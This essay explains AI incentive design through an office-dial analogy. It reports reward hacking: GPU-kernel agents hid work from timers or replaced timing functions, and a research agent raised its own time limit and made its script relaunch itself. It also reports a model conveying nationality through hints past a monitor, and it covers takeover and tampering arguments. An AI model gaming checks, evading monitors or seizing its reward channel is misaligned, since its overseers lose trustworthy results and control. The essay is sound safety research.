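An agent trained one step at a time has, in effect, a deadline after every reading, so it has no incentive to prepare to rig later readings. Longer deadlines also discourage such preparation, but less strongly. Their drawback is that the agent gives no weight to anything that happens after the deadline.

### Three kinds of deadline

So far, the office operator has added up the dial's readings until closing time. The operator could instead ignore the hourly settings and read the dial once, at closing time. Or the operator could give the agent a backlog of letters and count the minutes it takes to clear them. The signal is then the elapsed time, and the deadline comes whenever the agent finishes.

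| | Readings added up until closing time | One reading at closing time | Elapsed time is the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deadline | Every hour's reading matters | Only the effect on the closing reading matters | Every minute with the clock running adds to the signal |
| At the deadline | The last reading matters as much as any other | Everything depends on how things look | The agent needs somebody or something to stop the clock |
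| After the deadline | Indifference | Indifference | Indifference |

Suppose answering the letters takes four hours. If the readings are summed, an agent that idles for six hours and then works for four gets 56, while one that works well all day gets 20. If only the closing reading counts, both get 2. If the operator looks only at the top of the pile, the agent can do equally well by answering the top few letters and leaving the rest. It also gains nothing if the office is still in good order an hour after the closing reading.

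An operator can avoid some of this by reading the dial once, at a random hour and without warning. The expected reading is then the day's average, which is 5.6 for the late starter and 2 for the steady worker.

When elapsed time is the signal, the agent gains from anything that makes the clock stop sooner. It can work faster, persuade the operator to accept half-finished work, or do part of the task while the clock isn't running. Quality matters to the agent only up to the standard the operator insists on before stopping the clock.

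Under all three arrangements, a double-booked meeting next Thursday does not raise the agent's signal unless someone notices it today. The agent has no incentive to cause trouble next week for its own sake, but it will accept any amount of trouble then to lower the signal slightly now.

### How the time left affects an attempt on the operator

Disabling the operator usually takes preparation. Suppose the preparation adds 5 points to the day's total, perhaps because letters go unanswered in the meantime. With $h$ hours left, honest work adds $2h$ points, a successful attempt adds 0 and a failed one adds $10h$. The attempt therefore pays when

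$$5 + 10h(1-p) < 2h, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > 0.8 + \frac{0.5}{h}.$$

The attempt is worthwhile for the agent only if the chance of success is above 0.85 with ten hours left, or above 0.9 with five. At two and a half hours the threshold reaches 1, so even a certain success would only break even, and with less time the attempt always leaves the agent worse off.

If preparing involved no fixed loss, the threshold would be 0.8 at any hour, because a shorter day shrinks the gain from success and the penalty for failure in the same proportion. So the protection comes from that fixed loss, and the short horizon matters only because it leaves less time to recover it. A more capable agent might lose only half a point by preparing. Its threshold with one hour left would be 0.85, the same as the slower agent's at the start of the day.

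Reading the dial only once also weakens the protection. If the only penalty for setting up is bad readings earlier in the day, they don't count, and the threshold falls back to 0.8. The agent also needs to control the dial for just a moment.

A short horizon strengthens the incentive for misconduct that takes time to discover. Suppose hiding a complaint lowers the next hourly reading by 2, but the operator finds the complaint after four readings and adds 1 to every later one. With ten hours left, hiding the complaint takes 2 points off the agent's total and later adds 6. With five hours left, it later adds only 1, and with four or fewer it adds none.

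### Agents that can see the clock

An agent can respond to a deadline in these ways only if it knows how much time is left, and many learning systems do not. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that researchers commonly end each training episode after a fixed number of steps without telling the agent how many remain. The agent then cannot distinguish two moments that differ only in the time remaining, even though the total still to come is different and the best action may be too.

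The smallest example has two states. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. B is a trap where the agent loses 1 point at every later step. The best plan is to wait until the final step and then jump, since the episode ends before any penalty. An agent that sees the remaining time can learn this plan, but without that information the best it can do is stay in A.

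Deadlines also change how much risk is worth taking. In another of their tasks, a car has to reach an exit nine slots away before time runs out. Staying in the queue moves it forward with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 0.8 but causes a crash with probability 0.1. Suppose the car is one slot from the exit and that a failed attempt to overtake, if it doesn't cause a crash, leaves the car where it is. With one step left, overtaking is better. With two steps left, staying in the queue first and then overtaking if necessary succeeds 90% of the time, while overtaking first succeeds 88% of the time. In the experiment, the agent that was given the remaining time learned to adjust its risks to the time and distance left, while the standard agent learned various worse strategies.

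Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, also learned to throw itself forward just before the end of a 300-step episode to gain distance when its input included the time remaining. Pardo and colleagues call this a "photo finish". The robot would have fallen over if the simulation had continued.

That is the right behaviour if the task really ends at step 300. Often the limit is only a convenience, which lets researchers restart the robot in varied situations, and they want it to keep hopping. The mistake then is to treat a timeout as a true ending. Many algorithms estimate the value of a state from the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next state. At a true ending nothing follows, so the second part is zero. Pardo and colleagues argue that the algorithm should keep the second part at a timeout, because the task would have gone on. Written for costs, the value that the algorithm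 learns towards should be

$$y = \begin{cases} c & \text{at a true ending} \\ c + \gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including timeouts,} \end{cases}$$

where $c$ is the cost just received and $\hat v(s')$ is the estimated future cost from the next state.

For a signal minimiser, the error makes the future look better than it is. Suppose good work brings a reading of 2 at every hourly step indefinitely and $\gamma$ is 0.9, so the true discounted total is 20. If one step in ten happens to hit the time limit and the agent learns those steps as endings, its effective discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.81, and its estimate settles at $2/(1-0.81)$, or about 10.5. A penalty five steps away then carries about 35% of its full weight instead of 59%, so the agent gives too little weight to delayed harm, even though nobody intended the task to end.

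With the error corrected, Hopper trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In a task where a ball pushes a cube to one target after another, the corrected agent, trained for 50 steps at a time, far outperformed the standard one in tests lasting 1,000 steps.

An office agent that looks past closing time will take next Thursday's meeting into account, but it will also weigh the one-time penalty of disabling the operator against the benefits over all the days to come. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and an infinite horizon, the threshold for an attempt with a set-up penalty of 5 is 0.85 at every hour of the day, including the last. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it is 0.805. These figures assume that success or failure is permanent. Lengthening the horizon to prevent neglect therefore strengthens the incentive to seize control, while shortening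 it weakens that incentive but makes neglect more likely.

### An agent sealed in a room with its operator

One response is to keep a short horizon and arrange the surroundings so that nothing the agent does outside can matter before its deadline. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) design such an agent, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. BoMAI is based on AIXI and, like AIXI, is an idealised planner that no computer could run.

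BoMAI's computer sits in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters rewards between 0 and 1. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door opens, and the agent receives 0 for each remaining step. The agent maximises reward for the current episode only. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then its rewards for the episode are settled, so taking over the world wouldn't increase them. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) argue in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* that AIXI, by contrast, would come to believe, correctly, that its reward depended on which key somebody pressed on a certain computer. If there were a way to take over the world and control that reward, AIXI would find and use it.

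BoMAI receives a reward of 0, the worst on its scale, if the operator leaves early. If the same room used a dissatisfaction dial, readings of 0 after the door opened would give the agent a reason to drive the operator out, so the designer would have to count the remaining readings as 10, the worst score on the dial. Both designs give the agent a reason to keep the operator in the room until the episode ends, which is why it matters that Cohen and colleagues also limit the length of each episode.

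BoMAI has to learn how its rewards are produced, and it plans each episode using the world model it currently considers most probable. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions, which is more likely when the agent expects to learn more from the mentor. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of calling on the mentor tends to zero and that BoMAI eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor would. Both results assume that the true world and the mentor's true policy are among the hypotheses the agent considers. This assumption makes BoMAI impossible to run, because the agent has to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives.

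The proof that BoMAI becomes unambitious must also account for models of the world that differ about what the agent's reward is. In one model it might be the number the operator enters, and in another the number stored in the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the two models fit the agent's experience equally well. An agent that believed the second might trick the operator into starting an outside process that later changed the stored number.

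Cohen and colleagues address this by penalising models for the memory they use during an episode, but not between episodes. A model that needs $\ell$ cells of working memory gets a prior weight proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. A model can save memory by treating the outside world as frozen until the episode ends, unless it has outside events feeding back into the current episode's reward.

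Cohen and colleagues assume that every sufficiently accurate dangerous model uses more memory during an episode than the true model does. Under that assumption, they prove in Theorem 5 that the probability that the agent eventually plans only with harmless models tends to 1 as $\beta$ shrinks towards 0. As evidence for the assumption, they report that better-than-median programs on a public leaderboard of reinforcement-learning tasks used more memory in larger environments. This supports the idea that bigger worlds take more memory to model, but it is only weak evidence that dangerous models use more memory than the true one.

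The theorem also doesn't specify how long "eventually" is. For the period before then, Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument. They expect the agent to learn early on that an open door means no more reward, long before it knows enough about the outside world, which it never sees, to make elaborate plans there.

Inside the room, the agent still does best by giving answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues consider this tolerable because people can discover a faulty answer later and come back better informed. They take blackmail more seriously. An agent that doesn't care about the outside world could threaten to damage it unless the operator enters high rewards, and would have no reason to call off the damage afterwards. They reply that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat any threat by doing nothing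 after leaving. This works against an open threat, but an operator who always did nothing would have no use for the agent's answers, and one who acts on an answer may unknowingly introduce a hidden flaw into the outside world.

### Shorter horizons with borrowed foresight

BoMAI looks ahead to the end of an episode. MONA, introduced in the previous section, shortens the horizon to a single step and relies on an overseer's approval for the foresight the agent lacks. Its inventors, Farquhar and colleagues, also tested intermediate horizons, in which the agent counts the rewards for a set number of steps and then adds the approval.

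In the grid experiment with the camera, the agent had 50 steps, earned 1 point for each of two blocks it pushed into the hole, and lost 0.01 points per step. The longer the horizon, the more likely the agent was to block the camera. With poorer approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with very noisy approval, some horizons gave strong performance and no cheating. Longer horizons were safe when the agent needed two or three blocks to cover the camera instead of one. In a real task, nobody would know how many steps the shortest way of cheating takes, so designers would have to guess at a safe horizon.

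In one version of the experiment, the agent started out always blocking the camera. One-step training removed the habit, so the method can undo this behaviour as well as keep agents from discovering it. Farquhar and colleagues also show that longer horizons don't always bring higher rewards. In one constructed example, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and an agent that looks two steps ahead loses 91, because the one-step agent's choice happens to lead somewhere better.

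Two other experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. In the programming task, which had 649 training problems, the model wrote its own tests, and a second model scored whether the tests were correct but not whether they were thorough. The prompt told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at such problems for training to improve it. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model responded to a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, with a list already in order, and then a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained one step at a time wrote a program that sorted the list. The pattern held across ten runs of each method.

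In the loan task, the model first summarised an application without mentioning nationality, then decided on it from the summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that an applicant's cash flow predicted the right answer 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the best possible average without nationality was 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher, while a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality penalised it by less than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The one-step agent scored about 0.4. When the researchers changed only the applicant's nationality, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the one-step agent's did not.

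The researchers think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training began, so the monitor may not have taught the ordinary agent to hide what it was doing. In one run, they accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, which meant the agent was rewarded for mentioning nationality, and it still conveyed nationality through hints.

### When the clock is the signal

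Engineers often ask AI systems to make programs run faster, so the signal to minimise is elapsed time. Much of this work concerns GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy computation on graphics chips. A kernel must produce the right output, and its score depends on its measured running time.

*CUDA-L1* (2025) trained a language model to write kernels, with the speedup over a reference version as the reward. The timer measured only the chip's main queue of work. In the initial version, 82 of the 250 kernels started extra queues that the timer didn't measure, which gave an apparent overall speedup of 18 times. Telling the model not to cheat was not enough, so the researchers made the timer wait for every queue to finish. After this and other changes, the completed system had an average speedup of 3.12 times and a median of 1.42.

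The form of the reward probably made the problem worse. *CUDA-L1* divides the reference time by the kernel's time, so the reward grows without limit as the measured time approaches zero. Suppose the reference takes 10 milliseconds, a genuine improvement takes 5, and a kernel that hides its work appears to take 0.1. If the reward were based on the time itself, hiding the work would gain about twice as much as the genuine improvement. With the ratio, the genuine improvement scores 2 and the kernel that hides its work scores 100. Measured time can't fall below zero, which would limit what an agent could gain by tampering, but the ratio removes that limit. *CUDA-L1* partly restores a limit by smoothing the rewards, and it repeats the measurement on another chip whenever a speedup exceeds 3.

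*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark of 235 kernel problems, records a wider range of tricks. Agents moved work onto background threads, computed an answer once during the correctness check and returned a stored copy during timing, or returned a placeholder that did its calculation only when the checker read it. Some replaced the function that reports elapsed time, which alters the clock itself. The other tricks move work outside the interval the clock measures, as the office agent would by answering letters before the operator starts the stopwatch.

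The benchmark's defences include checking that nobody has replaced the timing functions and changing the inputs between runs. It also uses a floor above zero. For each problem, a separate tool estimates $T_{\text{SOL}}$, the shortest time the hardware should allow. If $T_b$ is the time of a baseline program and $T_k$ that of the new kernel, the score is

$$S = \frac{T_b - T_{\text{SOL}}}{(T_k - T_{\text{SOL}}) + (T_b - T_{\text{SOL}})}.$$

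With an estimated limit of 50 and a baseline of 100, a kernel that takes 75 scores 0.67 and one that reaches the limit scores 1. A reading below 50 triggers an inspection instead of a higher score. The estimate can be wrong because the tool bases it on the size of the data and not its content, so a time below it isn't proof of cheating. An agent that fakes a time of 60 won't trigger an inspection either. But a realistic floor, unlike a floor of zero, removes the reward for the most extreme readings.

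*SpecBench* (2026) reports that the measured score rose without real improvement in 73.8% of evaluations on a kernel benchmark, compared with 46.8% on a second coding benchmark. Under the basic setup, the kernel figure was 70.5% for GPT-5.1-Codex and 84.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. The gap between measured and real performance widened as agents got more steps. These percentages cover every way of raising the score without improving the program, so they don't show how often an agent interfered with a timer.

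METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, saw similar behaviour on a task where the agent had to make a script that trains a language model run faster while producing nearly the same model. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a replication attempt, says that METR reported hacking rates of almost 100% on this task. The easiest trick is to skip the training and copy the reference model's weights, the numbers that training is supposed to produce. The script's running time is then measured accurately, but the script no longer trains a model. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* describes agents exploiting the evaluation on GSO, another set of code-optimisation tasks, and argues that hard, realistic problems are enough to elicit this behaviour, without researchers deliberately making tasks impossible.

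*The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system that Sakana AI and its collaborators built to carry out machine-learning research without human help. The system planned experiments, edited the code and ran it. Experiments had a time limit but were not scored on speed. If one took too long, the system could fix the code and try again, up to four times. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reproduces two of the system's edits. In one, after hitting the two-hour limit, the system changed the limit to four hours instead of making the experiment faster. In the other, it added a command that made the script relaunch itself. Sakana's researchers said such behaviour happened occasionally but gave no rate.

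The kernel agents and the AI Scientist could both alter the clock that applied to them. The kernel agents benefited when it recorded too little time, and the AI Scientist when it allowed too much. There is no evidence in the account that the AI Scientist wanted more time for its own sake, since raising a time limit is an ordinary way to fix a script that keeps timing out. Researchers can prevent that particular edit by enforcing the limit from a program that the agent can't modify.

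### Signals set after the deadline

All of this assumes that the signal is final once the deadline passes. In practice, readings are recorded, and somebody may be able to change them later. The office operator might correct Monday's readings on Friday, or engineers might use a month of stored readings to train the next version of the agent.

This matters most for a reward-seeker, a trained model that represents how it is graded and acts to score well. Its target might be the number the operator first enters, or the number on record when someone eventually uses it. If nobody has ever revised a reading, ordinary training can't distinguish these targets, just as it can't distinguish BoMAI's two models of its reward. The difference appears only when someone offers to revise a reading.

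Suppose a rival firm tells the office agent that it will one day control the records, and that it will then rewrite today's total as 0 if the agent leaks a confidential letter. Leaking the letter takes time, which raises today's total from 20 to 30. If the agent assigns probability $q$ to the firm gaining control and keeping its word, leaking gives a lower expected total when $30(1-q) < 20$, which means $q$ is above one third. If the operators are sure to notice the leak and set the dial at 10 all day, $q$ has to exceed 0.8. The agent would serve whoever it expected to control the final record, who may not be the people it works for today.

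The firm's promise is weak because, by the time the firm could keep it, the agent has already done what the firm wanted, and the firm gains little by following through. The operators deal with the agent every day, so they can build a record of keeping their promises. They can also grade late themselves, by announcing that each day's readings will stay open for a month and that they will raise them if hidden problems come to light. The agent then has a reason to care about next Thursday's double-booked meeting, but it also has a month, instead of a day, in which it could gain from controlling the records.

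Discounting gives little protection, because if somebody revises Monday's reading a year later, the new number still gets Monday's weight. Training an agent one step at a time doesn't help either, because the reward for a single step can depend on events long afterwards if the record stays open. For a short horizon to be short in real time, the operators have to use each reading soon after they set it and never revise it, so they can't correct their own mistakes.

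## Guarding a low signal, and offering it as payment

An agent that minimises the expected total of its signal still has something to gain after the signal reaches zero, even though the signal can't go any lower. The expected total is smaller if the signal is almost certain to stay at zero than if it will only probably stay there, so a floor at zero doesn't make the agent modest in its aims.

Suppose the office agent has rigged its dial to read 0, and each hour there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody discovers this and holds the dial at 10 from then on. The expected total for a ten-hour day is about 0.55. If the agent locks the door and cuts the hourly risk to 1 in 10,000, the total falls to about 0.055. Another lock would lower it again, but by less. The agent has no reason to stop adding locks unless they add to the signal. If each tenfold cut in the risk added 0.01, for example, the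 agent would stop after two cuts.

The floor limits what the agent will risk for better security. On a ten-hour day, perfect security would save it only 0.55 points, so seizing the building would not be worthwhile if the attempt had a 1% chance of bringing a full day of 10s, which adds 1 to the expected total. An agent with no closing time has much more to gain from security. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the same hourly risk of one in 1,000 gives an expected discounted total of about 91, while a 1% chance of a permanent 10 adds only 10. So a floor restrains an agent with a short horizon far more than one with a long horizon.

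### The box and the camera

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would take this kind of guarding to an extreme. Cohen and Hutter summarise the argument in an article for The Conversation. The argument is about an agent that maximises reward, but the same steps apply to one that minimises a signal.

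In one thought experiment, a box displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera shows this number to an agent, which chooses its actions to make the number as high as possible. The agent has to learn from experience how its actions affect its reward. Every past reward has matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw, so the agent's experience fits two hypotheses equally well. If reward is the number on the box, the agent should improve the world, but if reward is the number the camera sees, it only needs to control what is in front of the camera.

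The agent can test the box hypothesis by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. Its reward then matches the number on the paper, which rules out the hypothesis. From then on, the agent tries to maximise the number the camera records.

Once the camera sees a 1, the only thing left for the agent to improve is the probability that the camera will keep seeing a 1. An asteroid, a cosmic ray or human interference could damage the camera, and the agent can always use more energy to make such damage a little less likely. Cohen and Hutter conclude that the agent would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth, and that a sufficiently advanced agent would win.

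The longer the agent's horizon, the more reason it has to run the test. Suppose the office agent reads its dial through a camera, good work brings a reading of 2, and trying a card marked 0 would add 1 point to the day's total. If the card works, it saves 2 points an hour. With nine hours left, the test is worthwhile if the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability above 1 in 18. If the agent could keep the card in place for 2,000 working hours, the probability would only need to be above 1 in 4,000.

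### The disputed assumptions

The argument rests on six assumptions. In a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen estimates how likely each one is to fail for agents whose builders make no special effort to avoid it. He deliberately makes the estimates optimistic about human survival. The last column gives the probability that an assumption fails for at least the stated share of very advanced agents.

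| Assumption | What might break it | Cohen's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does | An agent that does well without trying to work out where reward comes from | 10%, for at least 5% of agents |
| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | Built-in pessimism, or training that keeps it close to human behaviour | 40%, for at least 40% |
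| It has no large initial bias against the hypothesis that reward is a physical reading | A narrow world, such as one that contains only chessboards | 25%, for at least 35% |
| Testing the hypotheses costs little | A short horizon, or an agent that has stopped learning | 30%, for at least 30% |
| If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough options can probably manage it | A sealed room like that of the boxed myopic agent | 15%, for at least 10% |
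| An advanced agent can beat a weaker one wherever winning is possible | Agents that never become capable enough | 5%, for at least 1% |

Cohen estimates a 10% chance that every such agent breaks at least one assumption. He considers the assumptions about rational learning, initial bias and how little an agent loses by testing the most likely to fail. He adds the 10% to his estimates for other routes to survival, such as laws that governments enforce, and gets at most a 61% chance of survival. These are one person's judgements, and the differences between them are probably more informative than the total.

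Chess shows how an initial bias could protect people. For an agent that has only ever seen chessboards, "winning brings reward" is a much simpler hypothesis than one that includes the Earth, a computer and the memory cell that records the result. Cohen accepts this, but expects most useful agents to work in the real world and start with a detailed model of it. He also argues that an agent that dismissed reasonable hypotheses without evidence would be dogmatic in general, and therefore less competent. In the office example with the longer horizon, the bias would have to be about 4,000 to 1 to prevent the test.

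The sharpest dispute is over whether the agent would try to get reward at all, which Cohen discusses under the first assumption. Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that training an agent with reward need not make it seek reward. Cohen grants that an agent could play superhuman chess while caring only about chess. But suppose somebody gave an agent one unfamiliar video game after another and let it play each one 50 times. Cohen argues that, to do well, it would have to use the rewards to work out what counts as success, and then pursue that. He considers this deliberate reward-seeking, and thinks an agent that found it effective in games would find it effective elsewhere.

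Commenters on the essay replied that an agent can know where reward comes from without wanting it. A monk might know that a narcotic would feel better than any meditation and still refuse it because it would change what he cares about. Similarly, someone who studies a game's scoring in order to win may not want points that come from cheating. This seems right, within limits. Cohen's example shows that a capable agent has to model its reward, but his conclusion also requires that the agent would be content with a number on a piece of paper. A signal minimiser in the full sense would be content with that by definition, so Cohen's argument applies more directly to it than to trained systems whose goals nobody knows.

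Cohen also doubts that an off switch would help. Even an agent that couldn't conceive of anyone pressing the switch might set up a helper program to protect its reward, because a plan that needed its constant attention would be fragile. The helper would then keep guarding the agent's reward channel after the agent was switched off. He expects little from having a person approve each action, since a plan to gain power would have to look innocent anyway.

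### Tampering as the best policy

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about an agent that has never run a test like the one with the paper. They compare the agent to a bear cub that learns tricks for fish. Once the cub has grown into a grizzly and understands its own strength, it can take the fish from the trainer's hands and no longer has a reason to do tricks.

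An AI system's reward is a number in computer memory, which a general-purpose agent may be able to reach. Bengio and colleagues argue that even if people watch the agent too closely during training for it to tamper, it may still notice that each of its successes put a high value in a particular memory location, provided it understands computing and machine learning well enough. Writing the value there directly would work as well as completing any task. It would also give the agent the maximum reward at every step, including when it had no request to satisfy.

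Bengio and colleagues call this the uniquely correct way for the agent to generalise. It is correct in the sense that, under the assumptions of Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, a policy that tampers has the highest long-term expected reward. But training may not find that policy, and an agent that performed well in training may have learned something else.

The rest of their argument is about how the agent would keep the reward high. People who discovered the tampering might undo it or switch the computer off, and the computer needs electricity and spare parts. An agent planning for the long term would therefore behave well to avoid suspicion until it had a workable plan to take control. If so, a long record of good behaviour would be weak evidence of how the agent would act once it was strong enough to carry out that plan.

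The default value determines how much of this applies to a signal minimiser. If a missing signal counts as 0, the office agent would have a reason to guard its rigged dial against anyone who might restore accurate readings, but no reason to guard its power supply. If a missing signal counts as 10, the agent would have a reason to guard both.

### Paying with a number

Operators can also produce a perfect reading without effort, so they can offer the agent what it might otherwise seize. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered such a scheme in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage quoted in Steven Byrnes's essay *Reward button alignment*. Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is that nobody ever presses a certain red button. The button need not be connected to anything and could be made of Play-Doh. The AI only has to believe that the button is more likely to stay unpressed if it serves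 its operators than if it rebels.

Bostrom's refinement rewards the AI with secret strings of numbers that it values for their own sake and can't forge. Operators hand them out at a steady rate and destroy the rest if the AI tries to take them. The first string gives the AI 99% of all the satisfaction it could ever have, the second gives 99% of what remains, and so on, so the AI has very little reason to plan for strings in the distant future. Suppose rebelling carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next string, and cooperating carries less than a 1% risk. Cooperation then gives the AI a more than 99% chance of getting 99% of the possible satisfaction, which is worth more than 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801. If a failed rebellion would end the supply, rebellion is worth slightly less, at most 0.98, even if success would secure every string at once.

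The same reasoning appears in work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. An incentive argument in a safety case tries to show that a system would do better by behaving acceptably, even if it doesn't share its developers' aims. If $P$ is the chance that developers catch an attempt at serious misconduct, the condition is

$$U_{\text{default}} > (1-P)\,U_{\text{success}} + P\,U_{\text{caught}},$$

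where each $U$ is how much the system values that outcome. Developers could try to train a system for which these values are easy to set. Such a system is a "signal maximiser", because it cares only about a number that they control. They give it a reward of 0.9 by default, up to 1 for doing its task well, and 0 if they catch it. A successful attempt can bring at most 1 and a failed one brings 0, so an attempt pays only if its chance of success is above 90%.

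On the dial, the default is a reading of 1, excellent work brings 0, and detected misconduct brings 10. The threshold is the same as in the earlier calculation, where the operator gave good work an average setting of 1, but here the agent gets the 1 even for mediocre work, as long as the operators haven't caught it doing anything dangerous. Raising the default reward to 0.99 would raise the threshold to 99%, but only 0.01 of the reward would then depend on doing the task well. In general, a default reward of $d$ deters any attempt with a chance of success below $d$ and leaves $1-d$ for good work.

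The cap on the signal is essential. If a successful attempt could bring a reward of 100, the agent would try it at any chance of success above 0.9%. The same problem arises if reward is capped at 1 per day but a successful attempt would bring 100 days of reward to an agent that expected to work for only one more day. A cost with a floor of 0 avoids this if retirement also counts as 0, because extra days at 0 add nothing. Proposals to reward an agent with shutdown rely on a similar fact.

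Incentive arguments also depend on knowing what the system values, which is hard to establish. A system that secretly valued something else might accept the 0.9 every day and still rebel when it saw a good opportunity.

### The reward button

Byrnes's plan in *Reward button alignment* (2025) is for operators to connect the reward function of a future brain-like AI to a physical button on a wall, then press it a few times. He compares this to getting a person hooked on a drug, and expects the AI to want more presses. The AI should already understand the world when operators first press the button, and be able to watch the button on video. Operators should also remove any competing drives, or make sure they are much weaker.

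Byrnes usually considers it hard to give an AI an intended goal, but he expects it to be easy here. A press is conspicuous and always comes just before the reward, so the learning process will readily connect the two. An abstract goal, such as being helpful, would be much harder to instil. The AI also wouldn't need millions of presses, just as a person needs only one delicious meal at a restaurant to start planning to go back.

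Operators could then get a great deal of work by promising to press the button. In one of Byrnes's examples, the operator gives the AI $100,000 and promises to press the button if the account later yields $1 billion. The operator withdraws the money, then spends a year checking for law-breaking and other "funny business" before pressing. This requires competent lawyers and accountants, but no special skill at supervising AI. The AI must also trust the operator, who should therefore have a record of keeping such promises.

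Byrnes nevertheless calls it a terrible plan. The AI cares about the press and not about people's interests, so the arrangement lasts only while working is easier than manipulating the operator or seizing the button. After a takeover, the AI might force people to press the button, drug them into wanting to, or build a robot to do it. Byrnes isn't sure which, because it's hard to predict how learned desires will extend to new situations. But he thinks the AI would probably want to get rid of most or all people, since they could interfere with the button.

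Byrnes takes the idea of using the button as a first stage more seriously. Operators would promise to press it in return for a better method of aligning AI, so the arrangement would have to hold only until they had one. The AI might instead produce a plan that was convincing but wrong. To guard against this, operators could have two copies of the AI debate a plan and reward the more persuasive one. But both copies would gain from controlling the buttons, so they would have a reason to work together against the operators. He thinks subverting the arrangement would be easier than solving alignment and explaining the solution to people.

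He thinks better security would only delay the end. Bostrom's secret strings, perhaps with several people required to release each one, seem to him only slightly better than a button on a wall. Hiding the button from the AI would stop it from fixating on the button press, but he would still expect it to try to copy itself onto the internet and gain power there.

### Satisfying cheap preferences

Byrnes's plan would deliberately create a craving so that operators could exploit it. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) instead proposes granting unintended wishes that AI systems already have, when doing so takes few resources. For example, an AI might want a grader to give its work a high score. Developers could give it that score whether or not the work was good, as long as they hadn't caught it acting dangerously. If a system also wanted the score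 to change its weights, developers could make the change to a copy that they never deploy.

The essay compares such wishes to hunger. Hunger isn't a sign of good character, but a good person can be hungry. Most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, and feeding them removes that reason. A hungry dog may obey its trainer more eagerly, but only while the trainer seems the best source of food. It may ignore the trainer when it is out of sight or near a spilled bag of food. Redwood Research is most interested in work that resembles this second situation, such as safety research that people can't easily check.

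Developers find the right payment by experiment:

1. They take a task like those the AI will do in use, and choose a neutral outcome for when they catch it misbehaving, such as no payment.
2. They choose a fraction, for example 0.99.
3. They look for a payment that the AI values about as much as a 99% chance of the cheap outcome it wants most, with the neutral outcome otherwise.
4. They repeat this for other tasks, then pay the AI that amount whenever it appears to cooperate. They may add a bonus for good work.

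If an agent wants a dial reading of 0 and gets 10 if caught, its operators would offer it a reading of 0.1, the average of a 99% chance of 0 and a 1% chance of 10. Over a ten-hour day, the agent's total would be 1, instead of the 20 it gets for good work at the usual setting. An outsider who promised it a perfect record in return for a leaked letter could then lower that total by at most 1 point. Redwood Research lists this resistance to bribery among the benefits.

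The AI must also believe that it will get the payment. Redwood Research gives the condition for an AI with only cheap wishes: it won't attempt a takeover while its chance of success is below 0.99 times its trust in the developers, meaning the probability it gives to their keeping the deal. With trust of 0.8, the threshold is

$$0.99 \times 0.8 = 0.792.$$

The dial gives the same result. Cooperation brings 0.1 with probability 0.8 and 10 with probability 0.2, an average of 2.08. An attempt with a 79.2% chance of success has the same average, since it brings 10 the 20.8% of the time it fails. Making the payment perfect would raise the threshold only to 0.8, while raising trust to 0.9 would raise it to 0.891. Once the payment is nearly perfect, developers gain much more by raising trust than by improving the payment.

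The essay identifies three ways in which the deal could fail:

- The AI may have other wishes that are hard to satisfy. If 90% of its unwanted motivation was cheap to satisfy and 10% was a desire for power, satisfying the first part might leave the desire for power in charge.
- The AI may be very confident that it could take over. Redwood Research doubts that a vastly superhuman AI would stay under developers' control unless it was mostly aligned, and a weaker one might overestimate its chances.
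- The AI may not believe the promise. Developers have so much influence over what an AI believes that it could reasonably suspect them of having planted its memories of past payments. It might also expect them to stop paying once they no longer needed its trust.

Payment might also make the AI lazy, since it has less to gain from another attempt at a difficult problem. Redwood Research says that reviewers of the draft disagreed most about this. Some couldn't see why the AI would become less useful, and others thought it almost certainly would. More training might restore its effort, but it might also teach the AI to care less about the payment, which would weaken the deterrent.

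Finding out what an AI wants may be the largest practical obstacle. Claude Opus 4.6 received a draft of the essay and a choice of payments. It generally denied having preferences of its own. In one of two samples, it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, with $5 more for good work, and in the other it rejected both options. This is little evidence either way, since a model hiding its preferences might give the same answers as a model without any. The procedure also can't measure a wish for something that happens only once, such as permanent storage of the AI's weights, because developers can't honestly grant it in one trial and refuse it in the next.

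### Paying risk-averse AIs

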